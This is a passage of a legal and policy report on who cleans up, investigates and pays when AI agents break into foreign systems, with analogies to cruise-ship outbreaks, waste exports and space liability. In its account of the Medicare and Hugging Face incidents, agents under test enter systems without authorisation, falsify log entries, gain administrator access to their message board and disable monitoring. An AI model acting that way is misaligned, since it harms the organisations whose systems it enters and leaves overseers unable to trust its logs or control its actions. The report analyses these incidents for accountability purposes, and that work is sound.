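The same lawyers consider Clavijo's opposition inconsistent with the IHR. But the treaty binds Spain, which accepted the ship, so his objection broke no rule. If Madrid had given in to him and refused the ship, Spain would have been responsible.

IE University's *Hantavirus, the WHO, Humanity and Maritime Law* (2026) goes further, arguing that every state able to help people of any nationality in mortal danger at sea must do so. It relies on the "elementary considerations of humanity" in a 1949 International Court of Justice judgment. That case was about warning ships of a minefield, so it is a weak basis for a duty to open a harbour.

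### Tracing the contacts and cleaning the ship

The WHO told 12 countries that their citizens had left the ship at Saint Helena, which led directly to a case being found in Zurich on 6 May. Health workers eventually followed contacts in 33 countries and territories. These contacts included people on two international flights and the medical and airport staff who had helped patients before anyone knew about the outbreak. WHO (2026) recommended 42 days of quarantine and active monitoring for high-risk contacts, because symptoms can take that long to appear.

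People did not always go to their own country, because where they could safely quarantine mattered more than their nationality. The only Japanese national on board went to the United Kingdom, which monitored the passenger until 22 June, according to *Hantavirus Infection Cases on a Cruise Ship During International Voyage* (2026). The 38 Filipinos, all crew, were the largest national group. The Dutch government (2026) told parliament that the Dutch health institute had advised keeping them in the Netherlands for the full six weeks.

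The final count in July was 13 cases, 12 of them confirmed, and three deaths. All 13 people had travelled on the ship. WHO (2026) reported that 317 high-risk contacts had completed quarantine and 336 low-risk contacts had completed self-monitoring, with no further infections. WHO considers this proof that the response contained the outbreak. Containment was easier because the virus usually spreads only through long, close contact.

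The response was much weaker before 2 May. Passengers scattered during the three weeks between the first death and the notification. Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and Helen Clark, who had led the independent review of the Covid-19 response, asked for a review of whether the ship should have been more cautious after the first death.

Oceanwide hired a pest control company to disinfect the ship in Rotterdam, working with the national health institute, according to DutchNews (2026). The local public health service inspected the ship and found shortcomings that required extra cleaning. The ship was cleared on 30 May and left a week later to begin another cruise, NDTV reported. Under Article 27 of the IHR, a port authority may clean an infected ship itself or supervise the work, and the ship keeps its infected status until the authority is satisfied. Without that rule, the company might have sent the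 ship back to sea after the first cleaning.

### Who paid for the flights

Ara's *How will the repatriations of the passengers from the hantavirus cruise* (2026) reports the views of three Spanish law professors on whether states must repatriate the passengers and who should pay. Josep Maria Aguirre said that states, including the Netherlands as flag state, had no legal obligation to fly the passengers home. Alfonso González Bondia agreed that no international rule makes a state bear the cost, though states customarily help their nationals in emergencies. Pablo Girgado expected governments to pay first, but thought the shipping company or its insurer should be responsible in the end.

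The Dutch government still coordinated the help because the ship flew the Dutch flag, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. The government was also willing to carry passengers from countries that had no plane available.

Spanish officials first said that insurers or home countries would pay for infected passengers, and that the EU would cover 75% of the cost of jointly evacuating the rest. Two days before the ship arrived, they were still working out the details. A member of the Dutch House of Representatives later asked what the operation had cost and how much of it the government would recover from the shipping company, the insurers or the passengers.

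The IHR settle only part of this. A country generally may not charge travellers for medical examinations or quarantine that it requires, though it may seek reimbursement from their insurance, or from the shipping company for its own employees. It may charge for disinfecting a ship, but only at a published rate that doesn't exceed the actual cost and is the same for ships of every flag. It may not stop travellers or shipping companies from leaving because the travellers' care hasn't been paid for.

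### The Diamond Princess

Governments faced many of these problems after the cruise ship Diamond Princess returned to Yokohama, Japan, on 3 February 2020 with about 3,700 people on board. A passenger who had left the ship in Hong Kong had tested positive for Covid-19. The ship had started its voyage in Yokohama, but it flew the British flag and belonged to an American company.

Japan let the ship in but kept most people on it for two weeks. More than 700 of them caught the virus and at least 13 died. Japanese experts soon questioned the infection control and called for a re-evaluation of the international rules (The National, 2026). Some people were already infected when the quarantine began, so it did not cause all the cases, but crew members kept sharing cabins and serving meals. In 2026, some people wanted to keep the Hondius passengers on board for the whole quarantine period too, which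 Tedros called inhumane and unnecessary.

The ship's British flag mattered little in Yokohama, because Japan controlled the port, the doctors and the hospitals. Britain mainly arranged a flight for its own citizens. The United States flew out more than 300 Americans on 17 February, before the quarantine had ended, and other countries followed. Japan paid much of the cost of quarantine and treatment, and the cruise company refunded fares.

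In *Rethinking governance of public health emergencies aboard international cruise ships*, Li (2024) blames the weaknesses of flag state jurisdiction and the vague rule on additional health measures. The criticism is fair, since Article 28 covers a ship's entry and permission to land but doesn't specify which country should care for thousands of people afterwards. In *Legal Issues and Challenges in Addressing the Coronavirus Outbreak*, Zhao and Sun concentrate on the port states, which in practice had to do most of the work.

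### Canada's rubbish in Manila

In 2013 and 2014 a Canadian company sent 103 shipping containers to Manila, declared as plastic for recycling. Philippine customs officers found household rubbish in them, including used nappies.

The Basel Convention of 1989 covers this situation. It controls the movement of hazardous and household waste between countries, and the exporting country must have the importing country's consent in writing. A shipment is illegal if there was no consent, if someone obtained consent by fraud, or if the contents don't match the papers. Responsibility then depends on who was at fault:

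- If it was the exporter or the producer of the waste, the exporting country must make sure they take it back, or take it back itself. It has 30 days from learning of the shipment, unless the countries agree on another period. If return is impracticable, the waste must still go to proper disposal.
- If it was the importer or the disposal company, the importing country must see that the waste goes to safe disposal, also within 30 days.
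- If nobody can tell, the countries must cooperate to dispose of it.

For years, Canada treated the matter as a commercial dispute between two companies and said its law gave it no power to force the exporter to act. Its regulations did not treat the rubbish as hazardous, which left a gap between the treaty and Canadian law until an amendment in 2016. The same year, a Philippine court ordered the importer to send the containers back at its own expense, but the order had no effect. The Philippines meanwhile disposed of about a third of the waste itself.

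Political pressure ended the dispute, but it took more than five years to enforce a duty to act within 30 days. In April 2019 President Rodrigo Duterte threatened, not very seriously, to declare war on Canada, and in May he recalled his ambassador. Canada then paid a logistics company about 1.1 million Canadian dollars to bring the remaining 69 containers home. They left on 31 May, and a plant near Vancouver burned the waste.

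| | MV Hondius | Diamond Princess | Canadian waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received it? | Spain, after Cabo Verde refused | Japan, where the voyage had begun | The Philippines, which had not agreed to take rubbish |
| Who took it back? | Countries of nationality took most of the people, the Netherlands the ship | Countries of nationality, on separate flights | Canada, but only 69 of 103 containers |
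| Who paid? | Governments and the EU at first, with possible claims on insurers | Mostly Japan, with other governments paying for flights | Canada for the return, the Philippines for years of storage |

In all three cases, a government paid first and argued about the money later. This is reasonable in an emergency, as long as someone records what was spent.

### What an agent leaves behind

An AI agent enters without asking permission, unlike a ship seeking a harbour. By the time anyone notices the agent, the problem has already reached the victim, so the dispute is mainly about who takes things back and who pays.

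Copied data is the closest counterpart to the waste. Whatever an agent reads normally ends up in the record of its run, so after the Medicare breach OpenAI could hold an Australian agency's internal files in California without having wanted them. Other copies may be in third countries or, as in the Hugging Face attack, at an outside service and in a public dataset.

Agents also leave files and accounts behind, including the files on the Medicare server, the posts on the German-language wiki, the incomplete visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Deleting them can be a mistake. The police, for example, need to know that the tip was false, and why, in case somebody has already copied it into another file.

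Exposed credentials have no counterpart on a ship. Returning a stolen password does not help, because the operator or anyone who has seen the logs may still know it. The organisation that issued it has to cancel it.

The victim needs the operator's logs for all of this, because its own records may not show what the agent copied or where it sent the copies.

### Which clean-up duties could carry over

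The Basel Convention's duty to take waste back would become a duty to find and delete copies of the data. The operator would have to do this first, and the home state would have to make sure that it did. The duty should apply whenever an agent took data without permission, even if nobody can prove damage or intent. Canada's example shows that the home state needs a national law to enforce this duty, or it may be unable to order the company to act.

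Deletion must not come too early. If OpenAI had deleted its records of the Medicare breach in August, it could not have corrected its mistake about the credentials in September. A workable order would be:

1. The operator immediately gives the victim a list of the credentials, files and accounts involved, and adds to it as it learns more.
2. It locks the copied data away so that only a few investigators can open it.
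3. It gives the victim the logs that concern the victim's systems.
4. It deletes the data once the victim and the investigators no longer need it, and confirms this in writing.

Thirty days might be enough for the second and third steps, but it would be far too slow for a list of stolen passwords.

Someone independent should check the cleanup. The public health service in Rotterdam rejected the first cleaning by a firm the shipping company had hired, and an operator's first search for copies may be just as incomplete. The inspector could look at the operator's storage and backups, and ask whether it had used the run to train a model. Deleting a file doesn't remove what a model has learnt from it, so operators should keep runs that contain stolen data out of training from the start.

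A victim should also be able to ask for help. Cabo Verde had doctors but needed the foreign experts who boarded the ship, and a small country might need specialists just as badly after an agent enters its tax office's computers. The operator knows most about what its agent did, but the victim may not want to let the operator back into its network. The victim should be free to choose a neutral security firm or another government's experts, and the operator should pay.

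An agency or cloud company that can't deal with what an agent leaves behind should pass on the facts. Similarly, under Article 27 of the IHR, a port that cannot disinfect a ship may let it leave but must tell the next port what it found and what still needs doing. A web service that discovers stolen hospital records in an agent's account should warn the hospital before closing the account and deleting everything in it.

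The IHR's rules on charges would be a good model for recovering costs. A government could publish hourly rates for its investigators and testers, charge no more than the actual cost, and apply the same rates to domestic and foreign operators. Its staff would have to record their hours from the first day. Australian officials could not say how much time the Medicare breach had taken, so even an undisputed bill would have been hard to prepare. Claims for wider damage would still have to go through courts or governments.

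It is harder to decide who pays when the operator can't or won't. Under the Basel Convention the exporting country has to step in, and a similar rule would give the home state a good reason to supervise its AI companies. Most governments would resist paying for a private company's mistake, as Canada did. Compulsory insurance for operators that run large numbers of agents seems easier to accept, though insurers would need better records of past incidents to set a price.

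### Where the comparison fails

Take-back is a weaker remedy for data than for waste. Sending the waste back to Canada removed it from Manila, but sending a file back removes nothing, because the victim usually still has the original and other copies may survive anywhere. An operator can prove that it deleted a particular copy, but it can hardly prove that no others exist. The victim should therefore assume that any secret the agent read is no longer secret.

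Returning data can cause harm. An agent's log may contain patients' records from one country beside passwords from another, so handing all of it to one victim would expose the other victims' data. The operator would have to separate the material first, which takes time and requires its staff to read more of it.

An agent has no nationality or right to return. Twenty-three governments had some reason to fetch the Hondius passengers, who also had a claim to decent treatment. No country has to let an agent in, and shutting it down strands nobody. The home state is responsible because it can regulate the operator, which makes it more like the country that exported the waste than the country that issued a passenger's passport. Moving a running agent to its home state would usually be a bad idea, since it might carry stolen data and working passwords.

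The Basel rules cover cases where nobody can identify who is at fault, which would be useful for an agent with no known operator. The countries concerned would have to clean up together. Each could search the servers in its own territory, warn the owners of any data it found and keep a copy of the evidence. Without an operator to bill, the countries would also have to share the cost. A small country whose only connection is a rented server would have good reason to ask for help with its part.

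## Investigating the incident and answering for the damage

To recover its clean-up costs, a government has to prove what the agent did, and most of the evidence is in the operator's logs. OpenAI cooperated after the Medicare breach, but a less willing operator could have made Australia wait most of a year for that evidence.

### How a foreign government gets the logs

The quickest way to get evidence is to ask the AI company. OpenAI offered Services Australia supporting evidence in its first email, and American law doesn't generally stop a company from sharing records of its own tests. But the company chooses what to send. The law is stricter if a customer was running the agent, because many American providers cannot legally give a foreign government the contents of a customer's files or messages without an American legal order.

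If the company refuses, police can use mutual legal assistance, in which one country's authorities collect evidence for another's criminal case. Australia would send its request to the US Department of Justice, and an American prosecutor would ask a court to order OpenAI to produce the records. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. A 2014 Council of Europe assessment found that requests between countries normally took six to 24 months. The process may be faster now, but if Australia had sent a request on the day Albanese announced the breach and it had taken ten months, the logs would have arrived in late July 2027.

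The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty that both countries have joined, helps keep records from disappearing in the meantime. One member can ask another to preserve computer data, using contact points open at all hours. The second country must then have the data kept for at least 60 days while the first submits a formal request. A 2022 protocol adds faster procedures for emergencies, but only where there is a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety, so a break-in at a statistics portal would not qualify.

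Australia also has an agreement with the United States, in force since January 2024, that lets Australian authorities send orders directly to American service providers. The American law behind such agreements forbids foreign orders that target a US person, which includes any company incorporated there. Australian police therefore could not use the agreement to investigate an American AI company, though they could use it to get a non-US customer's records from one.

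These channels are all for criminal investigations, so the home state may have grounds to refuse if it thinks nobody committed a crime. A victim with a civil claim can ask an American federal court to order a company in its district to produce documents for a foreign proceeding. The judge has discretion, and the company can contest the request, so this can also take months.

American authorities had an easier time. On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, 15 state attorneys general asked it to preserve all its records of the incident, as Dempsey reports. Alabama issued a subpoena on 20 August, and California issued one on 30 September. An AI agreement could help affected states secure evidence more quickly if each home state promised to order its operators to preserve it within a day of a justified request. Host states should make the same promise,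 since hosting companies may delete their logs after a few weeks.

### METR's investigation as a voluntary model

METR's review of the Hugging Face break-in let outsiders examine the logs within days, faster than any legal channel could have. No government commissioned the review. METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, and its investigators went to the company's offices that evening.

METR's investigators had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after their drafts raised questions about the data. For the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' runs, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit OpenAI supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300, and METR revised its report substantially.

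The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could ask for more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had blocked its own researchers from accessing as well.

OpenAI set the review period, 26 June to 13 July, and the agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. One question, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. According to the summary by Redwood Research, whose researcher worked with METR, the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. A victim would ask about all three. The Medicare entry also took place about a week before the review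 period began.

METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that its staff knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but a public investigator with legal powers would not depend on companies' invitations.

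Even complete logs may be unreliable. Agents had deliberately falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts, although METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the machines that held their message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, so METR could not rule out that they had altered it. The AI tools that read most of the material ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. A court would probably want evidence from an earlier copy and from an analyst with no connection to the case.

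METR has proposed a fuller investigation, which would trace misbehaviour back to a model's training and assess whether the developer's fixes would work. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months, and that narrower inquiries could give the public basic facts sooner. Starting with narrower inquiries makes sense for a cross-border incident too, because a victim can repair its server without knowing how the model learnt to cheat.

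### How maritime law gives other countries a place

An AI company decides whether to let METR investigate. By contrast, after a serious accident at sea, the flag state must ensure that someone investigates, and other countries have a right to be involved.

The IMO's Casualty Investigation Code has been binding since 2010. It requires an investigation of every "very serious marine casualty", meaning the loss of a ship, a death, or severe damage to the environment. If the accident happened in another state's waters, that state and the flag state must consult on who will lead the investigation, though each keeps the right to run its own.

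The code also defines "substantially interested" states, which include the flag state, a state that suffered serious harm, a state whose nationals died, and a state with important information. The investigators must let these states take part as far as practicable. An interested state can ask for the draft report if it promises to keep it confidential, and it normally has 30 days to comment. The final report goes to the IMO.

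Under a similar code for AI, the United States would have had to make sure someone investigated the Medicare breach. Australia could have claimed a place in the inquiry both as the country harmed and as the holder of the server's records. Its investigators could have asked why OpenAI's monitoring missed the break-in for 54 days.

The threshold would have to be lower, since the breach killed nobody. Confirmed entry into a foreign government's system might be a sensible trigger. "As far as practicable" also allows a broad exception, because a company could say that its trade secrets make foreign participation impracticable. Governments could address this by giving a few cleared foreign investigators on-site access, much as OpenAI did for METR.

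The code is meant to prevent further accidents, so its investigators do not aim to assign blame or decide who should pay. Engineers may therefore speak more freely. But victims seeking compensation still need a separate legal case, and rules that protect witnesses may keep some of the best evidence out of that case.

### When a state answers for private conduct

The first possible defendant is the home state. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on when a state is responsible for breaking international law. Courts and governments use the articles widely, although they are not a treaty.

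Under the articles, a state answers for its own organs, such as ministries and armed forces, even when they exceed their authority. A company's conduct doesn't become the state's merely because the company is based there. It can do so in several situations:

- The company acted on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- The law gave the company governmental powers, and it was using them at the time.
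- The state later acknowledged and adopted the conduct as its own.

It is hard to prove that a state controlled someone else's actions. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but held that this was not enough to make the rebels' abuses American acts. A government contract with an AI company would fall far short of that standard if officials had nothing to do with the agent's run that caused the incident.

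The UK's AI Security Institute is in a different position because it is part of the British government. If its research system's unsanctioned actions had broken international law, Britain would have struggled to blame a private company.

A state can also be responsible for its own failure to restrain someone else. Lawyers call the duty to do so due diligence, and usually trace it to two old cases.

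In the first, a privately owned smelter at Trail in British Columbia sent sulphur dioxide across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for the damage up to 1932 and to let a tribunal decide the rest. The tribunal awarded another $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 it held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause such injury in another, if the harm is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. It also ordered controls on the smelter's emissions.

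The second is the Corfu Channel case, in which two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946 and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The ICJ still held Albania responsible in 1949, because it must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

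The court inferred what Albania knew from the country's close watch on the channel. It accepted that a victim often cannot collect evidence on another state's territory and may therefore rely more freely on inference. This approach would help a country whose evidence is on a foreign company's servers. The court awarded Britain about £844,000, but the two countries did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

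### Would the United States answer for the Medicare breach?

The agent's conduct was probably not attributable to the United States, because no published evidence suggests that American officials directed OpenAI's test or adopted its results.

Australia has a slightly better argument under due diligence, but showing that the US government knew about the problem is a serious obstacle. OpenAI's staff had seen agents breaking the rules in late May. Nothing published shows that the government had, and a company's knowledge does not automatically count as the state's. The US government also had no monitoring of AI tests comparable to Albania's watch over the Corfu Channel.

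Australia could instead argue that the United States should have known more. In 2010, ruling on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill, the ICJ said that diligence includes adopting appropriate rules and enforcing them with some vigilance. On that reasoning, the lack of a federal law on monitoring or reporting agents might itself be a failure of diligence. But the court was applying a river treaty to a familiar kind of pollution. Few governments had rules for agents under test in June 2026, so it would be hard to call the American omission unreasonable.

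The argument is stronger after 21 July, because OpenAI had by then publicly admitted the Hugging Face attack. American officials could have asked the company to search for other victims and warn them. If they had, and had followed up, Australia might have repaired the portal a month earlier. This would support a claim for harm caused by the delay, but not for the original entry, and it is unclear whether the delay caused any harm.

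States also disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. A UN expert group listed a version of it among voluntary norms in 2015. The United States told the UN in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a general legal duty, while several European governments take the opposite view. The harm may also be too minor for such a duty to apply. A flawed statistics portal is far less dangerous than a minefield, and even the Trail tribunal required serious consequences.

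Even if Australia had the stronger legal argument, the ICJ could hear the case only if the United States agreed, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s. In practice, Australia would raise the matter through diplomats.

The US government would find it harder to defend its conduct after a similar breach in 2027, because it now knows that agents under test can attack foreign systems and has published practices for controlling them. Ignorance would be a weak defense if the same company caused another breach and the government had taken no reasonable steps to prevent it.

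### The rule for satellites

Space law avoids most of these arguments. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the victim doesn't have to show that anybody was careless.

Launching states include the country that launches the object or arranges the launch, and the country whose territory or facility is used for it, so private launches are covered. If an American company's rocket takes off from Florida and lands on a farm in Ghana, the United States owes Ghana compensation. To protect itself, the United States requires the companies it licenses to insure against such claims, up to $500 million.

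The only well-known claim under the convention concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor. It broke up over northern Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about 14 million Canadian dollars on the search and clean-up but claimed only the extra costs, just over 6 million. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed, without admitting liability, to pay 3 million, about half the claim and a fifth of what Canada had spent. The case did not test the rule on private launches, because the satellite belonged to the Soviet state.

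Under a similar rule for AI agents, Australia could have claimed compensation from the United States without proving what American officials knew or first suing OpenAI. The treaty would need a new definition of damage, because the space convention covers only death, injury, harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. It is doubtful whether a copied password or a week of forensic work fits any of these.

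Governments might not accept such a rule for AI. When they agreed to it for space, few countries could launch anything, and most launches were government projects. A country may have thousands of companies running agents, and its government would be liable for damage any of them caused. It might accept liability for a smaller group, such as licensed operators that run thousands of agents at once, if the licence required insurance.

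### Why hacking laws fit agents badly

For now, a victim would mainly seek redress from the company, but the company may not be criminally liable. The Budapest Convention requires its members to criminalise unauthorised access to computers "when committed intentionally". The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also requires intentional access. A person commits Australia's basic offence only if they intend to cause the access and know that it is unauthorised.

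The OpenAI employee who started the Medicare run asked for a spending figure and probably never thought about Services Australia's server. The AI agent cannot be guilty because it is not a legal person. A prosecutor could show that OpenAI knew its agents sometimes broke in, but knowing about a risk is different from intending a particular break-in.

An unusual rule in Australian law might help, because it lets a court find intention or knowledge in a company whose "corporate culture" encouraged or tolerated the offence. OpenAI's reported neglect of warnings about monitoring could be evidence of such a culture. But the rule on the physical act refers to a company's employees, agents and officers, and "agent" there means a person with legal authority to act for the company. A court would have to interpret the word much more broadly to include software.

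Some experts think Australia should charge OpenAI, as Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports. The Lowy Institute's commentary on the breach, *Hostile acts without intent*, describes the model as hacking the system "of its own volition". A jury that believed this might acquit everyone at the company.

California has tried to bar this defence in civil cases. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, relies on this law in a suit filed in San Francisco in September. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST argues OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct.

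The suit alleges that OpenAI broke the state's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to. OpenAI calls the claim completely without merit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The new law removes one defense, but LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The outcome may depend on whether knowing that agents behave this way is enough, or whether someone at OpenAI had to know about the Hugging Face breach.

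### What a foreign victim could claim

A foreign government can sue a company in American courts. The table applies the main claims to the Medicare breach.

| Claim | What the victim must show | Main difficulty for Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentional access, and usually a loss of at least $5,000 | Intent |
| California's computer crime law | Knowing access without permission, and damage or loss | Knowledge |
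| Negligence | Carelessness that caused foreseeable harm | Courts often refuse claims for purely financial loss |
| Trespass to another's property | Interference that damaged the computer or impaired its working | No reported disruption of the portal |
| Product liability | A defective product that injured a person or damaged property | A research model that nobody sold |

The federal statute expressly rules out claims for the negligent design of software, which is close to what a victim of an unintended break-in would want to allege. It would otherwise suit Australia well, because it reaches many computers outside the United States and its definition of loss includes the cost of responding to a break-in and assessing the damage.

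Negligence looks the most promising of the five. OpenAI ran an experimental model on the open internet with reduced safeguards and little monitoring, and Australia should be able to persuade a judge that this was careless. Recovering money would be harder because Australia lost staff time, which is a financial loss, though its lawyers could argue that the files written to the server were damage to property.

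Australia could also sue in its own courts, since the damage happened there. OpenAI has business in Australia that a court could reach, but a small operator with no business there could ignore the case until Australia tried to enforce the judgment abroad. Californian courts generally enforce foreign judgments for compensation, but not foreign fines.

A new EU directive on product liability will soon make it easier for some victims to claim compensation. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI. The victim must prove a defect but not carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses, which would considerably ease the problem of the logs.

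But only individuals can claim under the directive, for injury, damaged property, or lost data that they did not use for professional purposes. A patient hurt when an agent disabled a hospital's equipment might get compensation, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover the cost of repairs. The directive also does not cover free open-source software supplied outside a business, or models that a company never put on the market or into service. Several of the agents in the 2026 incidents were research models that fell under this last exclusion.

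### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in. He avoids the problem of intent by claiming that OpenAI's way of developing models endangers the public, making it a "public nuisance" under state law, and that the company's promises about safety were deceptive. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

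Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). That count, like other counts of agent incidents, may include much milder misbehaviour.

OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to its published reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting misaligned behaviour. Its complaint about being the only defendant may be fair, but the reply is weaker as a defence because a problem that every lab knows about is easier to call foreseeable.

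The complaint also uses OpenAI's own disclosures. In early October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and Bonta cited this about six weeks later. Using disclosures this way may lead other companies to publish less.

Australia is not a party to the case, and the remedies Bonta seeks would not cover Australia's costs. It might still benefit. If the case goes ahead, OpenAI will probably have to hand over internal records, and some could become public. A court order to improve monitoring would also protect foreign websites, since OpenAI runs its tests from California.

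### The Commission's inquiries

The European Commission's AI Office has only requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic, a more limited step than some headlines suggest. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed the requests at a summit in Dublin, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported them on 14 October. The requests concern the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent them after judging the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient.

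On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. That was still the position on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The fine for breaking the rules is up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

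The companies' best defence is the AI Act's exemption for research and testing, since both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already contesting the Act's scope in October. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The Act gives that view some support. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The word would have little effect if nothing before release counted. But OpenAI can answer, as it can on reporting, that it never put the main model on the market.

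Article 55 also refers to risks "at Union level", which may be why the Commission asked whether the agents had reached any organisations in the EU. Timing could cause another dispute, because the duties had applied for a year but the AI Office gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August, after the break-ins. A fine would punish the company but would not compensate victims, in Europe or elsewhere.

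### Should operators pay regardless of fault?

Under strict liability, an operator would pay for the damage its agent did even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. American courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting.

The difficulty of proving carelessness is a good reason to extend strict liability to AI agents. To prove it, a victim has to know how the operator tested and monitored its agents, and the operator holds those records. Under strict liability, the victim would have to show only whose agent it was and what damage it did. Foreign victims would gain most because they have the greatest trouble getting the records.

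It also seems fair, because Services Australia had no part in OpenAI's test and nothing to gain from it. Even a careful company that launches tens of thousands of agents may cause a few break-ins, and under negligence law the victims would bear the costs. If the operator had to pay, it would have a reason to run fewer agents on the open internet and to watch them better.

Opponents can argue that a flaw in the Medicare portal contributed to the damage, and that an agency that expects full compensation may be slower to fix the next flaw. A court could reduce the payment where the victim was careless, but that would bring back some of the argument about fault that the rule is supposed to avoid. The law would also have to define damage narrowly, or every website that agents had visited too often could claim compensation from OpenAI.

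Small operators are a bigger difficulty. Someone who asks an agent to book a holiday is its operator, and it would be harsh to make that person pay because the agent broke into a hotel's computers, especially when the developer knows far more about the risk. The rule could apply first to companies that run many agents, and other operators could recover what they pay from a developer whose model was at fault. Public bodies and nonprofits that test models for safety might also do less testing if one mistake could use up their budget, so they would need affordable insurance or government backing.

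The most serious objection to strict liability is that, like a reporting duty, it could make companies look less carefully for incidents. If OpenAI had automatically owed payment for each incident it discovered, its lawyers might have questioned the need for the review that found the Medicare breach. Negligence law creates the same incentive, but it is weaker for a company that believes it was careful.

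The law on oil spills offers a compromise. After the Torrey Canyon disaster, governments agreed in 1969 that a tanker's owner would be strictly liable for pollution damage, with a few exceptions such as war. In return, the treaty capped the owner's liability, though an owner personally at fault could lose the cap. Tankers carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil had to have insurance, and victims could claim directly from the insurer.

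A version for AI agents could make large operators strictly liable for the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in, up to a cap, and leave larger losses to negligence law. An operator that knew about an incident and failed to warn the victim within a few days would lose the cap. Under this rule, OpenAI would have owed Australia for the forensic work from the start, and it could have lost the cap and owed much more because of its month of silence in August and September.

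## Who coordinates when several countries are hit

After the Medicare breach, Australia could deal directly with OpenAI, because one known company had entered one country's systems and was willing to talk. An agent that disrupts services in several countries at once is harder to handle. Someone has to notice that the cases are connected, find out which government can reach the operator, and stop the victims from interfering with each other's responses, as would happen if one wiped a server that another country needed as evidence.

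No international body is responsible for coordinating the response when an AI agent causes an incident in several countries. Governments would have to rely on the channels they use for ordinary cyberattacks, plus two newer ones meant for AI.

### National cyber teams

Most countries have a computer emergency response team (CERT), which helps organisations under attack and warns others. The first opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a student's self-copying program disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The next year another self-copying program, probably written in Melbourne, spread through NASA's network, and the existing response teams struggled to coordinate. In 1990 they founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which now has more than 700 member teams in over 100 countries.

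In the first hours of an incident, a national team can phone a colleague abroad, pass on the internet addresses behind the attack, and ask for help disconnecting a server. Teams mark their messages with a colour code that shows how widely recipients may share them, from red (only the people addressed) to "clear" (anyone may publish). The same labels would suit a warning about an agent that got in through a flaw nobody has fixed yet.

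This is probably the fastest channel available, because many of the people on it know each other and do this work every week. But teams have no general duty to answer requests, and many cannot order a company to do anything. Politics can also cut off contact between teams. FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, so a team trying to stop an agent on a server in Moscow would need another contact there. The Asia-Pacific teams have their own network, APCERT, which includes teams from both China and Taiwan, as few official bodies do.

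Police have a separate round-the-clock network under the Budapest Convention. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* points out that only the convention's members can use it, and only for law enforcement.

### The EU's crisis arrangements

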